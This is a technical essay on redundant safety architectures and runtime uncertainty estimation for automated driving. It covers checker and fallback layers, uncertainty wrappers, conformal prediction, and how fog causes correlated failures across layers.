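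Two channels can also make the same mistake. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) warns that a majority vote based on similarity may not pick the safe channel, and proposes an architecture called Daruma instead. Daruma tests every channel's planned path against every channel's world model, which makes nine tests for three channels. If only the lidar channel has detected the pedestrian, a path through her position passes in two world models and fails in the third, and the arbiter can count that failure against the path and choose another. In a similarity vote, the other two channels would have outvoted the lidar channel. But a false object in one world model also counts against every path that crosses it.

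### A safety layer that engineers can verify

Bansal and colleagues assign driving and collision avoidance to separate layers. The mission layer, in their case Apollo, drives the vehicle and may use any amount of machine learning. The safety layer contains only algorithms whose behaviour engineers can analyse completely. They concentrated on obstacles that the software fails to notice at all, because their earlier survey had found a proven or suspected failure of this kind in every fatal crash involving automated driving.

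Their safety layer finds obstacles by the geometry of lidar measurements and makes no attempt to tell a pedestrian from a post. With the lidar in their simulation, it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y metres at a distance of x metres if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

The rear of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, meets this condition up to about 21 metres away. From that range the safety layer calculates how fast the vehicle may go and still stop:

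v = −aL + √((aL)² + 2aD)

Here a is the braking deceleration, L is the delay before the vehicle responds, and D is the guaranteed range minus a small margin. With a = 7.5 metres per second squared, L = 0.01 seconds and D = 21.1 metres, the speed limit is 17.7 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. Fog absorbs the laser light and shortens the range. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues cut the limit to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog, so the limit in dense fog would be roughly 6 kilometres per hour.

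While the vehicle is running, the safety layer compares the obstacles it has detected with the objects the mission layer has detected. If the mission layer has missed an obstacle that the vehicle could hit, the safety layer brakes. If the missed obstacle poses no danger, the safety layer only reports the error, so that the mission layer can check that area again. If fog becomes too thick for the guarantee to hold but nothing else is wrong, the safety layer signals the mission layer to stop somewhere safe, since the mission layer is better at pulling over.

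The group tested this in simulation with a stationary vehicle in the lane. They ran each combination of eight starting speeds, from 5 to 40 metres per second, and ten starting distances, from 10 to 100 metres, ten times. In one configuration, they simulated the mission layer missing the obstacle. At starting speeds below the limit, the outcomes matched those of a vehicle that began an emergency stop at the start of the run. Some runs still ended in a collision, because no vehicle can stop from 15 metres per second in 10 metres. The safety layer took 7 milliseconds on average to find obstacles, about a tenth of the time Apollo needed.

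These results support the speed limit for one kind of obstacle in clear air. Both layers ran on the same computer, although the architecture requires them to be isolated. The guarantee also excludes very narrow objects. With a typical roof lidar, it excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres, so a second, lower sensor has to cover that area. The safety layer also stays passive if the mission layer detects an obstacle but plans a bad path around it. The group defends this by arguing that hitting a deer, for example, may be better than swerving into traffic, and that the safety layer cannot compare these options because it cannot plan a path.

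### A nominal channel with a safety supervisor

Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, propose a backup called the supervisor, which can drive, though less well than the nominal channel. One part of the supervisor checks the nominal channel for critical errors and decides when to take control. The other constantly prepares safe manoeuvres so that it can start driving as soon as control switches. The supervisor has its own sensors, similar to those in today's emergency braking systems, but also receives the nominal channel's objects, planned path and error reports.

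The supervisor takes over under two sets of conditions. Internal constraints concern the nominal channel's health, such as whether the vehicle is still following the planner's path. External constraints concern the traffic situation, such as whether the vehicle is too close to the one ahead. If another driver's mistake causes the danger, the nominal channel should carry out the safety manoeuvre, and the supervisor acts only if the nominal channel fails to do so. The group at KTH, the Swedish university where this work began, considers it impossible to define all hazardous situations in advance, so both channels also estimate the current risk and compare it with a threshold.

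The proposal included no measurements and left open whether a supervisor can compensate for weak perception in the nominal channel or mainly for breakdowns and programming errors. In AD-EYE, a later architecture from KTH, one unit of the second channel sets limits within which the first channel may drive, and a separate unit provides the fallback. Drago and colleagues note that nothing checks the fallback's own plan, so a fault in that plan can go undetected until the vehicle needs the fallback.

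### Who decides, and what a stop costs

In most of these designs, a small selector or voter makes the final choice, and designers duplicate it so that its failure cannot disable the vehicle. An earlier BMW system had no central selector. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes two channels whose control units each run part of the switching logic, with the nominal units in an "Active" state and the fallback units in a "Ready" state. Distributing the logic removes a single point of failure, but all the parts have to agree on which channel controls the vehicle. Eberhart (2023) and three co-authors developed a logic for proving that such architectures, including their fallbacks, are safe, and tried it on the case of a vehicle that has to pull over.

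Drago and colleagues calculated how four arrangements would perform on a motorway over 35,000 operating hours. They assumed that each complex component fails once in 100,000 hours, that 30% of those failures produce wrong output rather than none, and that the stored stop succeeds 85% of the time. The table ranks the arrangements towards the end of that period, from 1 (best) to 5. Voting appears twice because its result depends heavily on how often healthy channels disagree.

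| Arrangement | What settles the choice | Avoiding unsafe outcomes | Staying in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | A checker for each driving system | 1 | 2 |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | One checker for both driving systems | 2 | 4 |
| Voting, one disagreement in a million hours | Similarity of three plans | 3 | 1 |
| AD-EYE | Limits set by the second channel | 4 | 3 |
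| Voting, one disagreement in 10,000 hours | Similarity of three plans | 5 | 5 |

Voting ranks last on both counts even if the channels disagree only once in 10,000 hours, because each disagreement triggers a stored stop that may go wrong. Real channels may well disagree more often. *The Safety Shell* (2023) warns that different perception systems produce many insignificant differences, any of which can switch the vehicle to its fallback.

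The ranking changes again if the calculation runs until every vehicle has failed, either safely or unsafely. AD-EYE then has the highest share of safe failures, followed by the channel-wise version, because both stop driving early. Vehicles that keep driving with a failed part have more time to suffer a second failure. The model has not been tested against real vehicles, and two of the paper's five authors work for TTTech Auto. The model also treats failures as random events at a constant rate and leaves out conditions such as low sun and fog, so the ranking covers faulty components but provides little evidence about misread scenes.

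Giving up the driving task early is safe only if the vehicle can stop safely. Törngren and colleagues point to the left lane of a motorway and to tunnels, where a stationary vehicle is itself a hazard. Deciding to stop therefore requires much of the same information as deciding to drive: where the vehicle is, what is behind it and whether there is room at the side.

Experts disagree about how serious a false alarm is. Bansal and colleagues treat unnecessary braking as a loss of performance that is not critical to safety, but Werling and colleagues at BMW treat it as a hazard and set a separate safety requirement against unnecessary braking above a comfortable level. Their view seems right for traffic, where the driver behind may not react in time. If a shuttle's brake evaluates ten images a second and raises a false alarm in one image out of a million, the shuttle will brake unnecessarily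 about once every three ten-hour days. The designer can require several alarming images in a row, but the shuttle travels 0.8 metres further before braking for each extra image.

### The dispute over the checker

A simple checker can meet strict standards because engineers can analyse everything it does. Fenn and colleagues doubt that a simple checker is enough when the function it monitors uses machine learning. An output can be within its permitted range but unsafe in the current scene, such as a speed of 30 kilometres per hour when someone is standing on the crossing. To detect this, a monitor needs its own perception, and the more of the scene it can interpret, the harder it is to verify.

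*The Safety Shell* identifies limits in designs that add one simplified world model for safety. The extra model catches an error only if it does not make the same error at the same moment, and shared errors are more likely if one team develops both models together. Törngren and colleagues add that simpler, more defensive perception may catch some of the nominal channel's mistakes but also create new hazards through false alarms.

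The comparison by Drago and colleagues shows how far practice has moved from the simple checker. Their model treats checkers as complex components with the same failure rate as the systems they check. It treats only the voters and selectors as simple enough to verify fully, and these do not perceive the road. If a checker's perception is learned, it is as hard to verify as the doer's, and adding the checker helps only if the two fail in different scenes.

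Fraunhofer IESE wants the last layer, built by conventional means, to be responsible for safety, while the outer layers keep it from having to intervene. This way, engineers have to prove much less about the learned software in the outer layers. The lidar layer of Bansal and colleagues shows that this can work for a large obstacle in clear air, provided that the last layer also controls the maximum speed.

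A pedestrian who steps out three metres ahead is a harder case, because a shuttle travelling at 30 kilometres per hour cannot stop in time. It has to slow down while she is still on the kerb. A conventional layer can ensure this only by assuming the worst case, which makes the shuttle very slow. If the outer layers predict who is likely to step out, they carry part of the responsibility. Adler and Kläs accept that layers in complex environments must rely on AI, so the position fits a warehouse with low speeds and clear sightlines better than a town.

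### Which layers share their inputs

A designer can see much of this before testing by listing each layer's inputs, as the table does for one plausible version of the shuttle. The emergency brake has its own radar, but the checker uses the planner's object list. Low sun on the cameras can affect four of the seven layers, and an error in the shuttle's measured speed can affect every layer except the person on board.

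| Layer | Cameras | Main radar | Lidar | Brake's own radar | Map and position | Shuttle's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limits | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Nominal channel | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Checker | via object list | via object list | via object list | – | – | yes |
| Emergency brake | – | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Fallback | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
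| Person on board (own eyes) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Remote operator | yes | – | – | – | yes | yes |

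## How a system estimates its uncertainty about its surroundings

A layer that reads the shuttle's object list can allow for errors in the list only if it also receives an estimate of how likely they are. Unlike an average PFD, that estimate should be low in good light and rise at dusk, in rain or when the lens is dirty. Designers therefore want the system to calculate a separate estimate for each camera image while the shuttle is driving.

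### Where the uncertainty comes from

Uncertainty that is inherent in the observation and cannot be reduced is called aleatoric. It can come from the sensors or the scene. Every sensor adds noise to what it measures, which *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) gives as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. A parked van may also hide a pedestrian from all of the shuttle's cameras, and more training will not reveal that pedestrian.

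Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training pictures can reduce it. For example, the model that had seen few people in yellow clothes could be trained on more pictures of them.

A vehicle can also leave the conditions its software was trained for. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018) describes a sign-recognition model tested on German signs and then used on American roads, where the test results no longer apply. Conditions can change even if the vehicle stays in the same area. In 2017, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs. Because test data always come from the past, Kläs considers a mismatch with current conditions unavoidable in the long term.

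Kläs sorts the sources slightly differently, by how engineers can measure them. Model fit covers the errors that remain under good conditions, data quality covers the extra errors caused by poor input, and scope compliance is the likelihood that the model is being used where its makers intended. Fog is a data-quality problem in this scheme, but it belongs in two places in the other scheme because it hides detail and many training sets contain little of it.

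### The network's own confidence score

A neural network usually attaches a score to each result, which looks like a ready-made estimate. A classifier calculates a raw score z for each category and converts the raw scores into percentages with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network gives an image raw scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "post". Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If a larger network produces scores twice as high for the same image, "pedestrian" rises to 98%, although the ranking is the same. Fraunhofer IKS's *Playing it safe with machine learning* attributes much of the overconfidence of modern networks to this exponential effect. It also describes a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs, and that still divides 100% between "cat" and "dog" when given a picture of an elephant.

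A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. About 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, engineers group detections by score, compare the average score in each group with the share that was correct, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if 600 detections have an average score of 0.95 but 85% are correct, and 400 have an average score of 0.60 but 55% are correct, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

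*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration was getting worse even as networks made fewer mistakes. It found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. Dividing the doubled scores in the pedestrian example by two brings 98% back to 84%. The ranking doesn't change, so the network makes the same number of mistakes. The 2017 finding about calibration is now somewhat out of date. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), current image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data, and their calibration holds up better than that of older models when the data change.

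Temperature scaling also needs labelled data from the conditions in which the system will work, and for unfamiliar weather there may be none. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection performance fell by up to 62.9% at night. The widely used YOLO detectors had the best-calibrated scores, but the calibration measure covers only the objects a detector reports. A missed pedestrian has no score, so a well-calibrated detector can still miss many people.

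Kläs adds that a model may estimate its own uncertainty poorly because training tends to remove information that doesn't help with the model's main task. For example, knowing that an image has low resolution doesn't help a network recognise an object, but it is a good sign that the result may be wrong. A separate component can keep such information and use it.

### Uncertainty about one dangerous error

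Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, offer a definition meant for safety work. Certainty is a lower bound on the probability that an output is correct, at a stated level of confidence and given what is currently known. Uncertainty is the complement:

uncertainty = 1 − lower bound on the probability of being correct

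They relate uncertainty to a failure mode, a particular way in which an estimate can be wrong. In their example, a vehicle estimates how well the tyres of the one ahead grip the road. If the estimate is too low, the vehicle behind assumes that the one ahead cannot brake as hard as it actually can, and drives too close. An estimate that is too high only makes the gap larger than necessary. The uncertainty that matters is therefore whether the estimate is too low. For the shuttle, it is whether a person in its path is missing from the object list.

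A failure probability describes how often a component goes wrong, whereas uncertainty also depends on how much evidence engineers have. Suppose one detector makes no mistakes in ten tests and another makes none in 10,000. Both have an observed failure rate of zero, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 26% for the first and only 0.03% for the second.

A failure probability of 100% means that the output is definitely wrong, whereas an uncertainty of 100% means that nobody has any grounds for saying whether it is wrong. A shuttle that engineers have tested only in summer should report an uncertainty close to 100% on its first day in snow, even if its detector happens to work well.

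*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024), a later overview from Fraunhofer IESE, shortens the definition to the likelihood that the output deviates from the correct one in a particular way. This version is easier to remember, but it leaves out the confidence level, so it doesn't distinguish an estimate based on ten tests from one based on 10,000.

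### The uncertainty wrapper

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) introduced a wrapper that treats the network as a black box and calculates such an estimate for each of its outputs. Groß and colleagues call a model that comes with these estimates a data-driven component. Engineers would build the wrapper for the shuttle's pedestrian detector as follows.

The first step is to choose quality factors, which are conditions likely to affect the detector, such as rain, darkness, a dirty lens or the distance to the pedestrian. Each factor needs a measurement. For rain, this can come from a rain sensor or a small network trained to recognise rain in the image.

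The engineers then run the detector on a large set of labelled images and record the quality factors and whether the detector was right. An algorithm uses these records to build a decision tree. It might first divide the images into those with and without heavy rain, then split the rainy ones by distance. Each split separates cases in which the detector is often wrong from cases in which it is usually right. The final groups are called leaves.

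The error rates in these leaves are too low, because they come from the same images the algorithm used to choose the splits. So the engineers pass new images through the finished tree. These images must represent the shuttle's intended use, with about as much rain and darkness as the shuttle will meet. Suppose 1,000 of the new images end up in the leaf "light rain, daylight, pedestrian within 15 metres", and the detector is wrong in 12 of them.

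The observed error rate is 1.2%, but the true rate could be higher and the sample lucky. The engineers therefore look for the rate p at which 12 errors or fewer would occur in only 5% of such samples:

Σₖ₌₀¹² C(1000, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.9%, and the wrapper reports this figure whenever an image falls into the leaf. With 120 errors in 10,000 images, the observed rate would still be 1.2%, but the bound would drop to 1.4%. Small leaves give loose bounds, so engineers merge leaves that hold too few cases.

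A tree with eight levels of splits can have 256 leaves, and at a confidence level of 95%, up to 13 of their bounds would on average be too low. Published wrappers use higher levels, between 99% and 99.99%. At 99.9%, the bound in the example is 2.7%.

Finally, the wrapper checks whether the shuttle is within the intended scope, for example by comparing its GPS position with the permitted area. If there is a 5% chance it is outside, and the engineers assume that every result there is wrong, the certainty is at least 0.95 × 0.981 = 0.932, so the uncertainty rises from 1.9% to 6.8%.

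Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, built a wrapper that estimates the probability of error in pedestrian detection. They used about 1.2 million cases from a driving simulator to build its decision tree, and 400,000 each for calibration and testing. The weather in the calibration and test sets came from ten years of German records. The wrapper had a Brier score of 0.122, compared with 0.203 for always giving the average error rate. This score is the mean squared difference between the estimated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Almost none of the wrapper's score came from underestimating the errors.

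They were concerned that a tree's estimates jump abruptly. If it splits at 15 metres, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may get a much lower uncertainty than one at 15.1. They tried five smoother methods, and only the random forest, which averages many trees, had a slightly better overall score than the single tree, at 0.119. But the single tree is the better choice for a safety function, because underestimated errors contributed less than 0.000001 to its score, against 0.059 for the random forest.

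A more serious weakness is that the bound applies to the leaf as a whole. Suppose nobody had chosen low sun as a quality factor, and the detector was wrong in ten of the 20 images with low sun among the 1,000. The detector then fails half the time in low sun and in 0.2% of the other cases, but the wrapper reports 1.9% for all of them. The wrapper can miss the same triggering conditions as the designers because it depends on the quality factors they chose.

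The calculation also treats the 1,000 images as independent. If they come from ten drives, they provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent images would. The scope check has also been tested less than the rest of the method. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied the method to blood cell classification in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, but left out the scope check because all their samples were within scope.

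### Ensembles, conformal prediction and novelty detection

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. If four of them classify an object as a pedestrian and the fifth classifies it as a post, the disagreement indicates uncertainty. This works only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes, and networks trained on the same pictures may all miss the same person. Gerber and colleagues note that ensembles need a lot of computing power and give no statistical guarantee.

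*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images on increasingly distorted data. At the strongest distortion, an ensemble reduced OLMo-Base's calibration error by 0.182 but increased Prithvi-v2-300's by 0.027. Temperature scaling worsened calibration for several models.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. To reach 90%, engineers take 999 held-out images and record the score the network gave each image's correct category. They set a threshold that 900 of these scores reach. For a new image, the set includes every category whose score reaches the threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the guarantee requires no assumptions about the network or the distribution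 of the data.

The conformal prediction guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the new image must be like one more draw from the same pool as the held-out images. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that the guarantee may fail if conditions change. The guarantee is also marginal, so it holds only on average. If a tenth of the images come from night drives, the sets could contain the right answer 95% of the time by day and only 45% at night, and the average would still be 90%. The classic guarantee also doesn't describe the particular predictor that engineers have calibrated and installed. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes an additional guarantee for that case.

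Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, show what this means on the road. They used conformal risk control, a related method that can limit the share of objects a detector misses. A detector reports only objects whose score exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. The method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

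where n is the number of calibration images, R the average share of objects missed in them, and α the permitted share. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, an average miss rate of 19% passes, because 0.99 × 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.198.

With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, above the limit of 20%. With a threshold set on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for each condition met the limit, but at night they produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Using separate thresholds also requires knowing the weather, and the group's camera-based weather estimators could not identify fog reliably.

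A shuttle needs a much stricter limit than 20%. Since 1/(n + 1) cannot exceed α, a limit of one miss in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 images for each weather condition, with no misses in any of them. The collection that Taylor and colleagues used for fog, rain, snow and sand has 1,027 images in total.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods directly. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed for, while combining the two methods produced the best prediction sets. The researchers all work at the institute that developed the wrapper, so an independent test would be welcome.

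Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike those in the training data, such as an elephant when the training images contained none. Fraunhofer IKS describes two techniques. One compares the pattern of active neurons with patterns recorded during training. The other trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Engineers can set the false-alarm rate on familiar images, but they cannot guarantee what share of unfamiliar images the detector will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of them. The system can also misread a familiar image.

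| Method | What it reports | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A corrected score for each result | Nothing for a single situation | The calibration data match the conditions of use |
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement between networks | Nothing | The networks make different mistakes |
| Conformal prediction | A set of possible answers | The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, on average | New and held-out cases are exchangeable |
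| Uncertainty wrapper | An upper bound on the error rate for one answer | The bound holds for the leaf at the stated confidence | Representative, independent data and a correct scope check |
| Out-of-distribution detection | A warning about unfamiliar input | At most a false-alarm rate on familiar input | Unfamiliar input differs in the features measured |

### Several images of the same scene

A shuttle takes many images of the same pedestrian as it approaches, and combining them should reduce the uncertainty. The uncertainties for each image can be multiplied only if the errors are independent. For five successive images with an uncertainty of 10% each, this would give 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. In fog, however, the errors are not independent, because the same fog affects all five images.

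Suppose the fog hides the pedestrian completely in 8% of approaches, and in the others the detector misses her in about 2% of images at random. Each image then has a miss rate of about 10%, as before. But the chance that the detector misses her in all five images is about 8%, which is 8,000 times the 0.001% obtained by multiplying the five miss rates.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to combine uncertainties over time. The naive rule multiplies them. The opportune rule takes the lowest, which is valid if no estimate is ever too low, but when some are, it tends to pick those. The worst-case rule takes the highest, so one blurred image can cancel the benefit of nine sharp ones.

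Their own proposal adds a memory to the wrapper. The software takes a majority vote on what the images of an object show. A new decision tree estimates the uncertainty of this result from the usual quality factors and four facts about the series: the share of images that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the total certainty of the images that agree. As before, the engineers calibrate the leaves on held-out data, so the bound reflects how often the vote is wrong, including when the same fog affects every image.

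They tested this on German traffic signs, using 1,307 series of photographs taken while a car approached a sign. They added nine kinds of simulated disturbance, including rain, haze, backlight, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. Most disturbances stayed the same throughout a series, as they would on a real approach. They used stretches of ten images for calibration and testing.

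The network misclassified 7.89% of individual images. Majority voting reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average over the ten steps and to 3.69% at the tenth, but brought no improvement in the first two. If the errors had been independent, at least five of the ten images would have been wrong in only about 0.06% of series, compared with the 3.69% in which the vote was wrong at the tenth image.

The table gives the results for the voted answers. Overconfidence is the part of the Brier score that comes from underestimating the error rate.

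| How the uncertainties were combined | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Current image's estimate only | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Naive (product) | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Opportune (lowest) | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Worst case (highest) | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Time-series-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Multiplying has a slightly better Brier score than ignoring the earlier images, but its overconfidence is more than 100 times as high. The time-series-aware wrapper did best on both measures. Two of its four added facts, the share of agreeing images and the summed certainty, were enough to reach the same Brier score.

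At 99.9% confidence, the new wrapper could give an uncertainty of 0.72% in 65.9% of cases. This is less than half the ordinary wrapper's lowest uncertainty, and it applied to almost twice the share of cases. To support a bound of 0.72% at that confidence, a leaf needs at least 956 independent cases without an error. The calibration data came from only 392 recorded approaches, each repeated with 28 different sets of disturbances. The stated confidence therefore depends on counting several images of the same sign as separate evidence, although errors within a series were strongly linked in the experiment.

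The disturbances were also simulated, and Groß and colleagues left out the scope check because all their images were within scope. They expect the results to carry over to real weather. The overconfidence of zero on their test images doesn't establish this, because those images came from the same simulated weather as the calibration images.

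## How one perception error can defeat several layers

Suppose the shuttle approaches the crossing in fog while a pedestrian on the kerb is about to step out. The fog lowers the contrast of the camera image, and the object detector gives the pedestrian a score of only 0.2. The designers set the threshold for reporting an object at 0.5, so she does not appear in the object list. The shuttle may then hit her even if every later component works as designed.

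### A missed pedestrian, stage by stage

After detection, the tracking stage links detections from successive images into moving objects. To suppress false alarms, a tracker typically requires several detections before it confirms a new object. If the detector finds the pedestrian in only one image out of five, the tracker may discard that detection as noise. The prediction stage then uses each tracked object's earlier positions to estimate where it will go. In the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified the pedestrian.

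The planner keeps the shuttle at 30 kilometres per hour because the list contains no people. The checker reads the same list, finds nothing closer than a parked van 40 metres away, and approves the plan.

Combining several sensors can hide the degradation of one of them. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that fusion methods can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. The list that reaches the checker may therefore not show that the camera contributed almost nothing.

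The uncertainty estimate can fail too. The estimated probability that someone is missing from the list should rise in fog, but only if some component recognises the fog. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the network it watches and predicts the risk of each output. The monitor might learn to recognise fog, but it receives the same grey image as the network, so the image might mislead both.

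The table shows what each stage works with and which outside signal could still break the chain.

| Stage | Input | Result in the fog | Signal that could break the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Camera and lidar | Pedestrian missing from the list | Radar, which fog affects much less |
| Tracking | Object list | No track | Radar echoes that match no listed object |
| Prediction | Tracks | No predicted path | A map showing a crossing ahead |
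| Planning | Predicted paths | Shuttle keeps its speed | A speed limit set by a visibility sensor |
| Checker | Object list and shuttle's speed | Plan approved | A sensor of its own |
| Uncertainty estimate | Camera image | Low, or missing | A visibility sensor or weather service |
| Emergency brake | Its own radar | Brakes once she is in the path | Already independent of the list |

A monitor can find some other errors without an additional sensor. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) focuses on objects reported at the wrong position or speed, and combines sensor checks with plausibility checks. A plausibility check can flag a pedestrian who appears to jump five metres between two images, for example. But detecting an object that the perception software missed requires a redundant source of sensor data. According to the paper, a monitor simpler than the main perception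 software can also catch only some of that software's errors.

### What fog does to the calculation

Multiplying the layers' PFDs, as in the LOPA formula, gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. Let C be the conditions when a demand occurs, such as clear air or fog. The planner fails with probability p₁(C) and the checker with probability p₂(C). Assume for now that they fail independently under any given C, so both fail with probability p₁(C) × p₂(C).

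The ordinary PFDs, P₁ and P₂, are the averages of p₁(C) and p₂(C) over all demands. The covariance measures whether the two probabilities rise and fall together:

Cov(p₁(C), p₂(C)) = average of (p₁(C) − P₁) × (p₂(C) − P₂)

Multiplying out the brackets gives the average of p₁(C) × p₂(C), minus P₁ × P₂. Since the average of p₁(C) × p₂(C) is the probability that both layers fail:

P(both fail) = P₁ × P₂ + Cov(p₁(C), p₂(C))

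If either layer is equally reliable in all conditions, the covariance is zero and the simple product is correct. If both get worse in the same conditions, the covariance is positive and the product is too low.

Suppose 3% of the shuttle's demands occur in fog. The planner and the checker, which in this example has its own perception, each fail on 30% of demands in fog and on 0.1% otherwise. These figures are invented, like the others for the shuttle. Each layer's PFD is:

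0.03 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01

The probability that both fail is:

0.03 × 0.30² + 0.97 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0027

Both layers therefore fail on 0.27% of demands, 27 times the 0.01% that multiplying their PFDs would give. Almost all of it is covariance.

About 90% of the planner's failures happen in fog, where the checker also performs worst. As a result, the checker misses 27% of the planner's failures, although it fails on only 1% of demands overall. A test drive in mixed weather could confirm the 1% overall rate without measuring how often the checker misses the planner's failures.

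If the next layer, the emergency brake, has a PFD of 0.1 in all weather, ten demands a year lead to 10 × 0.0027 × 0.1 = 0.0027 collisions a year, instead of 0.0001. If the designer replaces the brake's radar with a camera, the brake might fail on 70% of demands in fog and 8% otherwise, so its average PFD is still about 0.1. But when the planner and the checker have both failed, it is almost certainly foggy, so the brake fails about 70% of the time.

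| Assumption | Collisions per shuttle per year | Collisions a year in a fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers independent | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Fog affects planner and checker | 0.0027 | 2.7 |
| Fog affects all three | 0.019 | 19 |

The average PFDs are practically the same in all three rows.

Even if the planner and checker never failed in clear air, the collision rate with an independent brake would stay at 0.0027. Keeping the shuttle off the road in nine out of ten foggy situations would reduce the rate to about 0.00027, provided that something detects the fog in time.

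The layers may not fail independently even within fog. Fog varies in density, and if both layers fail mainly in the densest fog, they will fail together more often than 0.27% of the time. In the extreme case, the checker reads the planner's object list, and pedestrians missing from that list cause all the failures. Both layers then fail together on the full 1% of demands.

### The beta factor

Engineers have a standard way to allow for redundant parts that fail together. The beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s, assumes that a fixed share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable all the channels at once. For two identical channels with a PFD of p:

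P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 5%, both channels fail on about 0.06% of demands, six times the rate expected if they failed independently. For hardware, engineers usually choose β with a checklist that includes physical separation, differences in design and maintenance. The value is typically between 1% and 10%.

The shuttle's planner and checker would need a β of about 27%. An analyst who chose 10%, which is at the cautious end of the range for hardware, would underestimate how often the two fail together by a factor of 2.5.

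A better checklist would not entirely solve this, because β depends on the weather. In a month without fog, the example's β is zero, so summer tests would underestimate it for November. The basic model also assumes that a common cause disables every channel, so it can't represent fog that often blinds the planner and checker but only sometimes the brake. And a designer can't tell from a single percentage whether to add a radar, collect more pictures of fog or slow the shuttle down. The model is a useful reminder that the product is too optimistic, but the covariance formula shows which conditions cause the problem.

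### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem decades before learned perception. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority result. The idea comes from hardware, where spare parts wear out more or less independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that independence does not immediately follow for design faults in software.

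Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a simplified anti-missile program. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. They received 15 sets of test data for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of random tests so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program.

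Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases. They compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Yet on some cases as many as eight programs failed together. At the 99% confidence level, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently, a conclusion Ganssle quotes in his blog on embedded systems.

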